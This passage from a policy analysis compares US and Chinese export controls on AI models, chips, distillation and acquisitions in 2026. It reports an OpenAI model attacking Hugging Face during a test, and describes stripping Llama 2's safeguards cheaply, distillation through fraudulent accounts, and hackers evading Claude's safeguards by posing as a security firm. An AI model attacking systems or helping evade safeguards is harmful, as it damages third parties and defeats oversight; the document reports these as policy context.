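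- **Encryption:** Published encryption software can remain subject to the EAR unless its source code is public and meets certain conditions. Since 2021, a programmer who posts source code with standard encryption has not had to tell anyone. If she invented her own cipher, she has to email the web address to BIS and the National Security Agency.
- **Guns:** Files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a firearm or its frame remain controlled when someone posts them online.

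BIS has no such exception for AI models. When it controlled advanced model weights in January 2025, it exempted open ones because it thought their economic and social benefits outweighed the threats, according to Caixin Global's *Detailed Explanation of New US Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025). BIS gave up little control through the exemption at the time, because Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, less than 40 percent of the threshold.

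### Whether the first upload is an export

Weights are unpublished until a developer uploads them, so the upload could in principle be an export of controlled technology. The best evidence against this is an official answer that used to be in the EAR. A scientist wanted to send a foreign journal a paper describing technology that needed a licence for nearly every country. BIS answered that she didn't need a licence, because the regulations did not cover technology that the transaction itself would make public.

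BIS removed these questions and answers from the regulations in 2016, but the current text still treats a manuscript as published when its author submits it to a foreign editor for publication. The same reasoning should apply to a developer who posts model weights publicly.

Commerce Secretary Lutnick could still send the developer a letter the day before the release. In one respect, he would have a better case than he had against Anthropic, because an open release would send the weights abroad. But BIS can use these letters only for items subject to the EAR, and published technology is excluded. He could reply that the weights were unpublished when the letter arrived. That seems the weaker argument, but most developers would probably obey the letter while their lawyers studied the question.

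BIS could avoid this argument by adding model weights to the existing exceptions, which cover encryption and guns. A developer would then have a stronger free-speech claim than Anthropic's customers did, because the government would be restricting publication directly, as it did in the encryption cases of the 1990s.

### What China requires for a new open release

MOFCOM's October 2026 draft, Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026), excludes AI technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source releases, academic papers or similar means. The draft therefore doesn't apply to the published weights of Kimi K3, for example.

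Press reports differ on how new releases are treated. AsiaOne refers to "simplified licensing", and 财新's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) to automatic licences, while some reports about DeepSeek and MiniMax describe registration and others approval. MOFCOM's own texts explain most of these differences, since they show that the requirement changes when the catalogue becomes final.

Until then, a developer only has to register with China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部), as companies must do before licensing listed Chinese technology for use abroad. An open licence lets anyone in the world use the technology. This fits the state media account, relayed by the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (2026), that DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and then completed open releases.

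Once the catalogue is final, a developer will need a licence to publish restricted technology, but officials are supposed to grant it automatically. MOFCOM's spokesperson said that open-sourcing AI technology would qualify for "automatic licensing and other facilitation", so companies could essentially export as soon as they reported. "Simplified licensing" is a looser term for the same plan.

Even if licences are granted automatically, a developer who uploads a restricted model without one will probably have broken the rules, although the model becomes public a moment later. The exclusion would protect people who download the model afterwards, but not the developer. This is the main legal difference from the United States, where the first publication probably needs no permission.

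The Chinese texts leave some practical questions open:

- The registration form asks for the recipient and destination, which an open release doesn't have in any ordinary sense. The authorities have not explained publicly what DeepSeek should have written there.
- The spokesperson's list of cases for automatic licences includes open-sourcing, joint research and work on international standards, but not new academic papers. The list is not exhaustive, so officials may treat papers the same way. A researcher with an unpublished method for training a restricted model would be wise to ask.
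- Automatic licences seem to be available only for restricted technologies, so a developer probably could not publish a model trained on core data.

### One release under both systems

The table compares a developer in Seattle with one in Hangzhou, each of whom has trained a model with 3 trillion parameters and plans to post the weights. It assumes that the model contains no prohibited technology and that BIS has not sent a letter.

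| What the developer does | Seattle | Hangzhou, under the interim rule | Hangzhou, if the draft becomes final |
|---|---|---|---|
| On Wednesday, licenses the weights privately to a cloud company in Paris | Subject to the EAR, but probably no licence | Registration | Ordinary licence |
| On Friday, posts the weights for anyone to download | Probably no licence | Registration | Automatic licence |
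| On Saturday, sends a copy of the public weights to a company in Dubai | Not subject to the EAR | Outside the controls | Outside the controls |
| The next week, licenses its unpublished training code to the company in Paris | Subject to the EAR, but probably no licence | Registration | Probably an ordinary licence |

Under China's rules, the Hangzhou developer could wait up to 45 working days for permission to give the weights to one company in Paris, yet it could publish them to the whole world almost at once. A developer that doesn't mind giving its model away would therefore have an incentive to release it openly and avoid the slower procedure.

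### Why nobody can recall the copies

Officials have their best chance to control a downloadable model before its release. They can ask the developer to wait, test the model or refuse permission, and only one organisation has to comply. Within a day or so of release, they would have to find everyone with a copy.

Copying even a very large model doesn't take long. 钛媒体's *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里* gives Kimi K3's size as 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the file would be 2.8 terabytes, and a company with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could download it in a little over six hours. The company could then share the file without returning to the original website.

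In 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers. Someone posted them publicly about a week later. Meta sent takedown notices, but copies continued to circulate.

A government can still make a published model harder to use by controlling the chips needed to run it. Kimi K3 would need at least 20 Nvidia H200 chips just to hold its weights at one byte per parameter. But users can compress a model so that it runs on fewer chips, and many companies already own enough.

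The Commerce Department was able to cut off access to Fable because its users depended on Anthropic's servers. It couldn't have done this with an open model. Yet the American framework for voluntary testing excludes open models, according to Axios, so the government doesn't review the models it would be unable to withdraw later. Excluding them seems backwards if the purpose is to catch dangerous capabilities, though it spares small developers a review that many of them couldn't afford.

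### How widely people use Chinese open models

Chinese open-weight models are among the most widely used in the world, but different measures give very different impressions.

Longpre and colleagues (2025) found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that models from Chinese developers accounted for about 17 percent of downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, in the year to August 2025. This was slightly more than the share for American developers. Download counts are a poor measure of the number of users because automated systems often download the same model repeatedly.

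*State of AI* (Aubakirova et al., 2025) measured actual use across about 100 trillion tokens of text that passed through OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models. The weekly share of Chinese open models rose from as little as 1.2 percent in late 2024 to nearly 30 percent in some weeks of 2025, and averaged about 13 percent over the year. OpenRouter attracts people who like to switch between models, so these figures probably overstate Chinese models' share of use elsewhere.

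The investment firm Menlo Ventures found a much lower figure among American businesses in late 2025, when Chinese open models accounted for about 1 percent of their language model use through APIs. Menlo is a major investor in Anthropic, which sells competing closed models. Its figure also wouldn't fully count use by companies that download a model and run it themselves, and being able to do that is one of the main reasons to choose an open model.

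These figures are from 2025, and Chinese models have probably gained users since then. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported in August 2026 that more and more foreign AI companies were using Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi and DeepSeek. Some large American companies use them too. Airbnb's chief executive said in October 2025 that its customer-service agent relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which he called fast and cheap.

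### The case for restricting open weights

Supporters of restrictions worry mainly about misuse. A company that hosts a model can monitor its users and close suspicious accounts, but someone who has the weights can run the model privately and remove its safeguards with further training. *BadLlama* (Gade et al., 2023) describes removing the safeguards from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

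Better safeguards may be possible. O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed texts related to biological threats from the training data of small models. The models then withstood 10,000 steps of further training on such material, but they could still use dangerous information that a user put in the prompt. Protecting against hacking this way would probably be harder, because repairing software requires much of the same knowledge as attacking it.

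The argument also depends on whether an open model lets attackers do anything they couldn't do already. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call this the *marginal risk* and find too little research to measure it for most kinds of misuse.

Before releasing its open model gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI tried to measure how much danger the release would add. Wallace and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. It still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, and was at most slightly more capable in biology than existing open models. This is good evidence that the release added little danger. It is much weaker evidence about a future open model that can hack as well as Mythos. Such a model would give attackers abilities they could otherwise get only with safeguards, if at all.

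Another worry is that open releases help rivals catch up. In 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had used an early Llama model to build a tool for military intelligence. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce the ban. Meta replied that a single outdated American model was irrelevant when China was investing so much in its own models. Chinese developers were by then publishing better models themselves, which supported Meta's argument.

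The same worry exists in China. Zhao Qiuyan, a researcher quoted by Global Times, describes the proposed AI controls as a new measure to prevent proliferation. Yet officials plan to grant automatic licences for open releases, so they seem to think the benefits of openness are worth some loss of control.

### The case for leaving them open

Researchers benefit most clearly from open models. Studying how a model works internally requires its weights, and an API usually provides only answers. Developers could give the weights to selected researchers instead, but when Meta did this with LLaMA, the weights soon leaked. Open models can also help defend against cyberattacks. Caixin reported in July 2026 that an OpenAI model had attacked Hugging Face during a test, and that an open model from the Chinese developer Zhipu helped repair the vulnerability.

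Chinese officials also have strategic reasons to favour open releases. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* argues that China cannot accumulate as much computing hardware as the United States, so it publishes models and lets developers around the world improve them. This partly offsets American chip controls. Open weights can also help Chinese chipmakers compete with Nvidia, whose CUDA software has long made switching to other chips inconvenient for developers.

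The American government has mostly agreed that openness is valuable. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, recommended that the government monitor open-weight models for risks but not restrict them yet. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to publish open models, partly to keep the world from depending on Chinese ones.

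The strongest argument against an American restriction on downloadable models is that users could switch to Chinese ones, as they have already shown they will. By autumn 2025, Alibaba's Qwen models had overtaken Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family on Hugging Face, although no export control had made Llama harder to obtain. A BIS restriction on Llama would probably have sent users to Qwen even faster and done little to prevent misuse.

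But this argument holds only while another developer offers a comparable model. It is convincing for an ordinary chatbot but much weaker for the first open model to cross a dangerous threshold. It also assumes that China will keep letting its companies publish their models. If the draft becomes final, Chinese officials could slow new releases by no longer granting licences automatically, which would make an American restriction harder for users to avoid.

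## What each country's rules cover and miss, tested on eight transactions

Posting weights online is only one way for an AI model to reach foreigners. The table applies the rules of early December 2026 to that case and seven others. "Covered" means that a country's export controls or investment rules apply to the transaction, even if the company doesn't need permission.

| Transaction | Status | What the company needs |
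|---|---|---|
| A Brazilian customer uses an American model through an API | Unsettled | No licence, unless BIS sends the developer a letter |
| A foreign employee handles unreleased weights in an American laboratory | Covered | Probably no licence, unless BIS sends a letter |
| An American company puts closed weights on its server in Singapore | Covered | Probably no licence for the weights |
| A Chinese company rents American chips in Malaysia | Covered above 12,000,000 TPP | An American licence, which the supplier or data centre has to obtain |
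| A Chinese laboratory posts the weights of an advanced model | Covered | Registration now; an automatic licence if the October draft becomes final |
| A Chinese company runs a restricted model on its own servers abroad | Unsettled | Possibly registration now; a licence, perhaps automatic, under the draft |
| A rival distils a model through its API | Unsettled in the United States, not covered in China | No licence, though false accounts may break other laws |
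| A foreign company buys a Chinese AI start-up | Covered, mainly by investment review | Clearance from Chinese security reviewers, and registration if the technology is in China |

### American models at home and abroad

Suppose a hotel in Recife answers guests' emails with an American model. BIS has long advised that remote use is not an export, but Commerce Secretary Lutnick's June letter treated it as one. Mayer Brown says the letter can be read broadly, so that any foreigner's use of a hosted AI service could need a licence, or narrowly, as an attempt to control only models with dangerous hacking abilities. On the narrow reading, the hotel would probably not need a licence. That reading seems more plausible because Lutnick did not restrict Anthropic's other models, but BIS has not confirmed it.

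A researcher from India who works on unreleased weights in San Francisco has far more access than the hotel does. Her work probably involves a deemed export, but her employer probably needs no licence because BIS removed the control-list entry for model weights in November.

If the American company copies the weights to a server in Singapore, it is clearly exporting them. The exclusion for encrypted storage stops applying once the company decrypts the weights to run the model. BIS still controls the weights less strictly than the chips that run the model. The company probably doesn't need a licence to export the weights, but if a Singaporean company owns the data centre, its supplier needs a licence to send it advanced chips.

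### A Chinese model in a Malaysian data centre

American and Chinese rules can both apply to the same data centre. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) mentions a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips in Johor, Malaysia, for Alibaba. Under the November rule, Speedmatrix or its supplier, not Alibaba, would have to apply for an American licence if Alibaba used more computing power than the threshold allows.

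The threshold allows about 760 Nvidia H200s, enough to run many copies of a finished model. A closed model the size of Kimi K3 would need at least 20 H200s, so Alibaba could fit more than 30 copies at one site without a licence. The number would be lower in practice because each copy also needs memory for users' requests.

Under the Chinese draft, copying a restricted model to Johor would also need a Chinese licence. MOFCOM has offered automatic licences to companies that use their own clouds abroad, but here the servers belong to someone else. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) cites a Reuters report that researchers at major Chinese laboratories are asking whether the rules cover training or running models on foreign-owned servers.

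Training is the harder question because the Chinese definition of a technology export requires a transfer out of China. If Alibaba trained a model in Johor, the finished weights might never have been in China. Officials could argue that the training code and data came from China, but the definition, read literally, wouldn't cover the weights.

The American rule partly closes this gap for Beijing. BIS makes it harder for Chinese companies to rent enough chips to train models abroad, which gives them a reason to train in China, where the export catalogue clearly applies. Alfredo Montufar-Helu of the consultancy Ankura told Reuters that Beijing prefers to keep research and intellectual property in China while companies sell access and operate abroad.

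For most models, China's October draft is milder on posting weights than what Chinese legal experts proposed in May. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) describes the roundtable at which they suggested three levels of control. Developers would file basic open-source tools with officials and submit more advanced ones to a security review. They could not release the most sensitive models publicly, or could offer them only in China. The October draft instead promises automatic licences for open releases of restricted technology.

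### Distillation and the dispute over Kimi K3

A rival can distil a model without receiving its weights. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains that the rival can train a weaker model on the stronger model's answers, and can also have the stronger model grade the weaker one's work. Distillation is common among American companies too. Elon Musk testified in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent.

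American developers object mainly to the scale and secrecy of Chinese companies' distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had held more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed about 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The accounts averaged roughly 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could also reach, so distillation may be hard to spot by looking at one account at a time.

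#### The accusations and MOFCOM's reply

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Five days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese laboratories that had built their models on "theft". *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) quotes his claim that officials were finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. He said the company had built an internal platform that let it switch between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*.

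Neither official seems to have published evidence that outsiders could check. The dates also limit how much Fable could have contributed to K3, because Fable had been available for only about 18 days when K3 came out. A model of that size takes much longer to train, so Moonshot could have used Fable only near the end. The dates don't rule out distillation, though, because training on another model's answers often comes late and can be quick, and Moonshot could have distilled earlier Claude models for months.

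A White House official also said that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's chief executive disputed this (Stan, 2026, *White House*). Schwartz's *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* reports that BIS was formally investigating whether companies like Moonshot had access to advanced American chips. Chip access is a more ordinary export-control question than distillation. If Moonshot had restricted chips in China, someone probably broke the law by supplying them, but renting them abroad was generally thought lawful in July.

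MOFCOM replied on 27 July. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), its spokesperson said the accusations had no evidence or legal basis. The spokesperson argued that Chinese models had appeared too soon after the leading American ones for distillation to explain them, and that some already led the world. The spokesperson also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and accused Washington of a double standard.

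The timing argument somewhat weakens the specific claim about Fable, but it does much less to weaken a claim about years of distillation from successive models. The charge of a double standard is also only partly fair. An American company that downloads an open Chinese model and trains on its answers generally has permission to do so. Anthropic bars Chinese-controlled companies from its services, so one that uses false accounts to get around the ban lacks permission, even if it uses the same training method.

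In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency jointly accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation and recommended defences to American developers. MOFCOM responded the next day in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026).

#### Laws that might apply

Export controls fit distillation poorly. Most of a model's answers are not controlled technology, and BIS's advice on remote use protects a distiller as much as any other customer. Sokhansanj considers the alternatives in American law:

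- **Copyright:** Distillers don't copy the model's code, and text that an AI system writes by itself has no human author to own it.
- **Patents:** Training on answers doesn't by itself copy a patented method.
- **Trade secrets:** A developer would struggle to show that answers available to any customer are secret.
- **Terms of service:** Distillation often breaks the developer's contract, but a breach of contract is not usually a crime.
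- **Computer fraud:** After a Supreme Court decision in 2021, using a system for a forbidden purpose is generally not an offence if the user was allowed in. Using false accounts to get around a block might be.

Trade secrets are the most contested of these. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* notes that American law lets a company buy a product, study how it works and build a competitor. A developer could respond that distillation copies the reasoning that makes the product possible, not just the finished product.

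Sokhansanj wrote in July that the trade-secret case would be different if distillers could obtain a model's full hidden reasoning, but that there was no evidence of this. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic alleged in October that distillers were extracting reasoning traces from Claude. If those traces were hidden from ordinary customers, a trade-secret claim would be stronger than it looked in July.

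Computer-fraud law still seems the best fit, because it applies to the false accounts rather than the training. But it would be hard to enforce against a company in Beijing. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) says existing laws are probably not enough against large, coordinated campaigns.

Bessent responded by threatening sanctions and the Entity List. Putting Moonshot on that list would restrict what suppliers could send it, including chips that are not currently controlled. If remote use is not an export, the listing might not stop Moonshot from using Claude. It also would not forbid Americans from downloading Kimi K3, because the list restricts exports to a company, not imports from it. Zhou found that the government had not listed any company over distillation by mid-October.

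The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act in April by 43 votes to none, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. The bill would require officials to assess distillation campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, and would authorise sanctions against them. Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging the government to pass it in mid-November. Another bill, from October, would have federal officials write guidance on preventing distillation, according to Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*.

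The main dispute about such laws is whether to punish distillation itself or only the fraud around it. The Center for Data Innovation complains that the April bill relies too heavily on violations of terms of service, which companies write for themselves. Fedasiuk would impose sanctions for large-scale fraud but not for distillation itself, because a ban could not work when any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data. That seems the better approach, since a broad ban would also catch American developers who distil models for ordinary purposes.

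#### The developers' own defences

For now, developers' technical defences seem to do more against distillation than any law. Anthropic's October measures stop users from altering a conversation's history, look for attempts to collect answers in bulk, and make suspicious use more expensive. The company says they cut the reasoning that distillers could extract by 90 to 99 percent. It also reports that its detection system has a false-positive rate below 0.1 percent, which could mean either the share of alarms that are false or the share of innocent users who are flagged. On the second reading, the system could flag up to 1,000 in every million honest customers.

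There is some evidence that such defences work. The Business Times reports, citing one anonymous person familiar with the matter, that the Chinese developer Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5 partly because of better safeguards against distillation. However, Z.ai released another new model that month.

The Chinese draft does not control distillation through an API. One of The Straits Times' sources said officials had discussed making the theft of AI technology an offence under the national security law, but it is unclear whether that would include distillation.

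### Meta's purchase of Manus

Buying a whole company is a more direct way to get its technology. Manus is an AI agent that browses the internet and writes reports. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan before it moved to Singapore in the summer of 2025 and laid off staff in China (ChinaTechNews, *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal*, 2026). Meta bought the company in December 2025 for about $2 billion and began building its technology into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

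China's National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, opened a security review in January. In a one-sentence statement on 27 April, it prohibited the foreign acquisition and told the parties to withdraw. It gave no reasons and did not name Meta, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026).

#### The legal basis

The order came from the office that runs China's foreign investment security review under rules from 2021. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) explains that a foreign investor must file before taking control of a Chinese business in certain sectors important to national security, including key technologies and internet services. An investor can have control with less than half the shares if it could still materially influence the company's decisions, staff, finances or technology. The review has three stages, of 15,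 30 and 60 business days, and officials can extend the last one.

Manus was a Singaporean company by the time Meta bought it, but its technology and founders came from China. The NDRC referred to the Manus "project" instead of a particular legal entity. O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) interprets this wording as a sign that officials were looking past the company's legal form to the Chinese business behind it.

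Officials had also considered export controls. O'Melveny points out that these could not have reversed the purchase, because they apply to transfers of technology and not to the ownership of a business. The technology export catalogue also doesn't seem to have had a specific entry for AI agents when Manus moved to Singapore, and the ministries proposed one only in October 2026. A competition review could have blocked the deal, but it would have taken longer and required published reasons.

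#### The outcome

*Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026) reports that Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus by June. In August, Manus told some users to back up their work because it would delete data they had created since Meta bought the company on 29 December. Manus announced its return to independence around the start of September, with its founders back in control. *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta's $2 Billion Deal* (China Money Network, 2026) says the ownership is still unsettled and mentions discussions about Tencent becoming the largest shareholder.

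The order restored control of the company, but Meta's engineers had already worked with Manus's technology for months and would keep what they had learned. A review before the sale would have protected the technology better.

The October registration rule covers some foreign takeovers, so it gives Chinese officials earlier notice of similar deals. But Manus had moved abroad before Meta bought it, and a start-up in the same position could argue that its technology was no longer in China. The NDRC's order suggests this argument would fail.

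### Limits on staff and investors

China can also restrict travel by people who know how to build a model. During the Manus review, officials reportedly stopped two Manus co-founders from leaving the country, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *China blocks Meta's acquisition of AI firm Manus*. If so, this may help explain how Beijing could enforce an order against a Singaporean company and an American buyer.

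New regulations gave such restrictions a clearer legal basis from 15 September 2026. CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026) explains that MOFCOM and other authorities may stop a Chinese citizen from leaving the country if that person has broken export-control or technology-trade rules and may have endangered China's industrial or technological security. An engineer who sent restricted code to a foreign company without a licence could be barred from leaving China as well as fined.

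This power depends on a violation, but The Straits Times has separately reported that China expanded travel curbs to leading AI staff at private companies. American export controls generally restrict what a researcher may share with a foreigner rather than whether she may travel.

Beijing has also tightened control over investors. In April the NDRC said it would examine foreign investment in Chinese AI companies much more closely, particularly to curb American investment, according to *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*. Broad rules on overseas deals followed in early June. At meetings that summer, officials discussed restricting who could fund Chinese AI start-ups, though it is unclear whether they will.

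Since January 2025, US Treasury rules have also restricted certain American investments in Chinese AI, chips and quantum technology. A California fund that wanted a large stake in a Shenzhen developer of AI agents might therefore have to satisfy both the US and Chinese governments, even if the developer never sent the fund any technology.

### What neither system covers

**Domestic use.** Export controls do not cover an American who uses an American model to break into a US hospital's computers, or a Chinese company that uses a Chinese model to attack a Chinese competitor, because nothing is exported. Other laws prohibit both acts. China's chatbot registration rules apply domestically, but they are not export controls.

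**Internal use by the developer.** A company can use an unreleased model in its own research without an export licence, unless it gives foreign staff access to controlled technology. The bill against distillation would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models during tests in July 2026, because OpenAI was testing its own models. Hansen cites the attack as a reason to pass the bill, which she thinks would give American developers more time to make their models safe. She may be right about the extra time.

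**Most model outputs.** Both countries control certain know-how, and an answer containing it could in principle count as an export. For example, a Chinese chatbot might give a user in Germany a restricted method for making battery materials. The October draft exempts API access to restricted models, but MOFCOM has not made clear whether the exemption would also cover the battery method. A provider could hardly check every answer against both countries' lists. In practice, essays, ordinary code and business plans leave both countries freely, even when a rival collects them for distillation.

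**Independent rediscovery.** Export controls cover an item and its copies, not the idea behind it. If a French company used its own methods and data to train a model that could hack as well as Mythos, neither the United States nor China could require a licence for it merely because their own developers had similar models. The AI Diffusion Rule would have covered some weights that foreigners trained on advanced chips, but BIS has since dropped that control.

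This matters most when several developers have similar capabilities. Two weeks after Lutnick restricted Fable and Mythos, OpenAI previewed a model whose hacking ability rivalled that of the earlier Mythos. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese cybersecurity company 360, has said China needs to develop its own Mythos. American officials can make that harder by withholding chips, but no law lets them stop Chinese researchers from working out the methods themselves.

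## Whether withholding technology achieves its aims

An export control can block the technology it covers and still fail to achieve its aim. If BIS kept every restricted chip out of China, but Chinese developers trained equally good models on Huawei's chips, American companies would have lost sales for no benefit.

The argument for withholding a technology has four premises:

1. The government controls something that others cannot soon get elsewhere.
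2. It can enforce the control.
3. The delay is long enough to be useful.
4. The benefits exceed the costs to the country that imposes the control.

An export control can fail to stop a technology from spreading and still give a government bargaining power. Controls rarely prevent the spread permanently, but a government can bargain with a technology as long as the other side wants it now.

### China's supply of advanced chips

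Advanced AI chips fit the first premise best. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also several times as powerful. Epoch estimates that Huawei's output will have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and Nvidia's that of 23 million. By this measure, Huawei's output is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent using Epoch's upper estimate.

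Export controls explain much of this difference. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that feed data to an AI processor. Chinese factories make little of it, so Huawei has relied on foreign stockpiles and smuggling. Epoch reached its estimate by working out how many AI chips the memory from each source could support and adding up the results. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, also can't buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, so it fits only about half as many transistors into a given area as Nvidia's manufacturer does.

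Epoch doesn't expect Huawei to close the gap with Nvidia before 2030. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much memory in 2028 as Chinese factories could supply, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations claims that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's output by 2027 wouldn't bring it to half of Nvidia's. That seems exaggerated. A hundredfold increase on Epoch's 2026 figure for Huawei would be almost four times Nvidia's current output, although Nvidia's output is growing too.

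The usual objection to export controls is that they push China to replace American chips sooner. Beijing has also encouraged this replacement. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes that after Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 again in July 2025, China restricted imports of the chip, apparently to give Chinese manufacturers customers. The restrictions may benefit China in the 2030s, but they worsen its chip shortage in the 2020s, which officials were apparently willing to accept.

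### How much gets through

The same report estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. Epoch combined two separate estimates. One starts from the almost 300,000 H100 equivalents that prosecutors and journalists say went missing, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of Chinese resellers by how much each probably sells.

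The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch assumes that investigators have found between 10 and 80 percent of all smuggling, so the total could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, most of China's AI computing power would have been smuggled.

Enforcement of the chip controls has been poor by most standards, but the median estimate of smuggled computing power is only about 3 percent of the world's AI total, so the controls still left China far behind. Chip controls can work despite leaks because each smuggled chip adds only a little computing power, whereas a single leaked copy of a model's weights can be duplicated for everyone.

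Controls on a hosted model have a different problem, which is that officials have no warehouse to inspect or serial numbers to check, as the R Street Institute points out. A foreigner can disguise their location, and an American can forward the model's answers abroad. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) recounts how state-backed Chinese hackers got around Anthropic's safeguards in 2025 by posing as a security company, and used the Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations.

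### The gap in computing power

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in its dataset in March 2025, and China about 15 percent. The dataset captured only 10 to 20 percent of Chinese capacity, so these shares are approximate.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* later used customs records and production data to estimate that 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. Customs records can miss smuggled chips, and they count chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia as Malaysian, so China probably has access to somewhat more than 10 percent. It would still need several times as much to match the United States.

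The difference is even larger between individual sites. Epoch estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest American data centre.

The United States had more money and better chipmakers before the controls began, so some of this gap would exist without them. Forecasts of what China would buy if it could are therefore more useful than the gap itself. The Institute for Progress estimated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026 if it banned all chip exports and nobody smuggled any. Approving exports of the B30A, a weaker version of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, would greatly reduce that advantage. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028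 or 2029 at the earliest.

Both organisations favour strict controls and assume that Beijing would let its companies buy the chips, though its treatment of the H20 makes that doubtful. But Epoch's figures support the general point. Three million H200s would have more than three times the computing power of everything Huawei makes in 2026.

### The gap between models

A government restricts chips because of what people can do with them, so the gap between models matters more than the gap between chips. Researchers measure the model gap in two main ways.

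Some sources compare the test scores of US and Chinese AI models. Caixin Global (2026) reports a comparison from Stanford University's AI Index, and ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports one from Bloomberg Intelligence. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives a later figure. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) follows the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis.

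Others ask how long ago an American model reached the level of the best Chinese one. Epoch AI and the American government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), combine many tests and give models more credit for solving harder problems. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) applied this approach to Moonshot's Kimi K3 and compared the result with the Artificial Analysis index. Clark (2026) quotes results on hacking from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in *Import AI 465*.

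| Period | Source | Comparison | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to late 2025 | Epoch AI | Best models on a combined index | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| April 2026 | Caixin Global | Top models' scores | 2.7 percent |
| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 on nine tests | About 8 months |
| June 2026 | ChinaTechNews | Top models' scores | 6 percent |
| First half of 2026 | Clark | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 on hacking | 4 to 7 months |
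| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index | About 1.5 months |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3 on Epoch's index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| October 2026 | China Daily | Top models' scores | About 3 percent |
| December 2026 | Huxiu | Best models on the Artificial Analysis index | 18 points |

Percentage scores are the least informative figures, because two models can both score above 95 percent on a mathematics test that has become too easy, even if one is far better at long projects. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 scored 97 percent on one such test and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100 percent. On an unpublished test of translating programs between computer languages, DeepSeek V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

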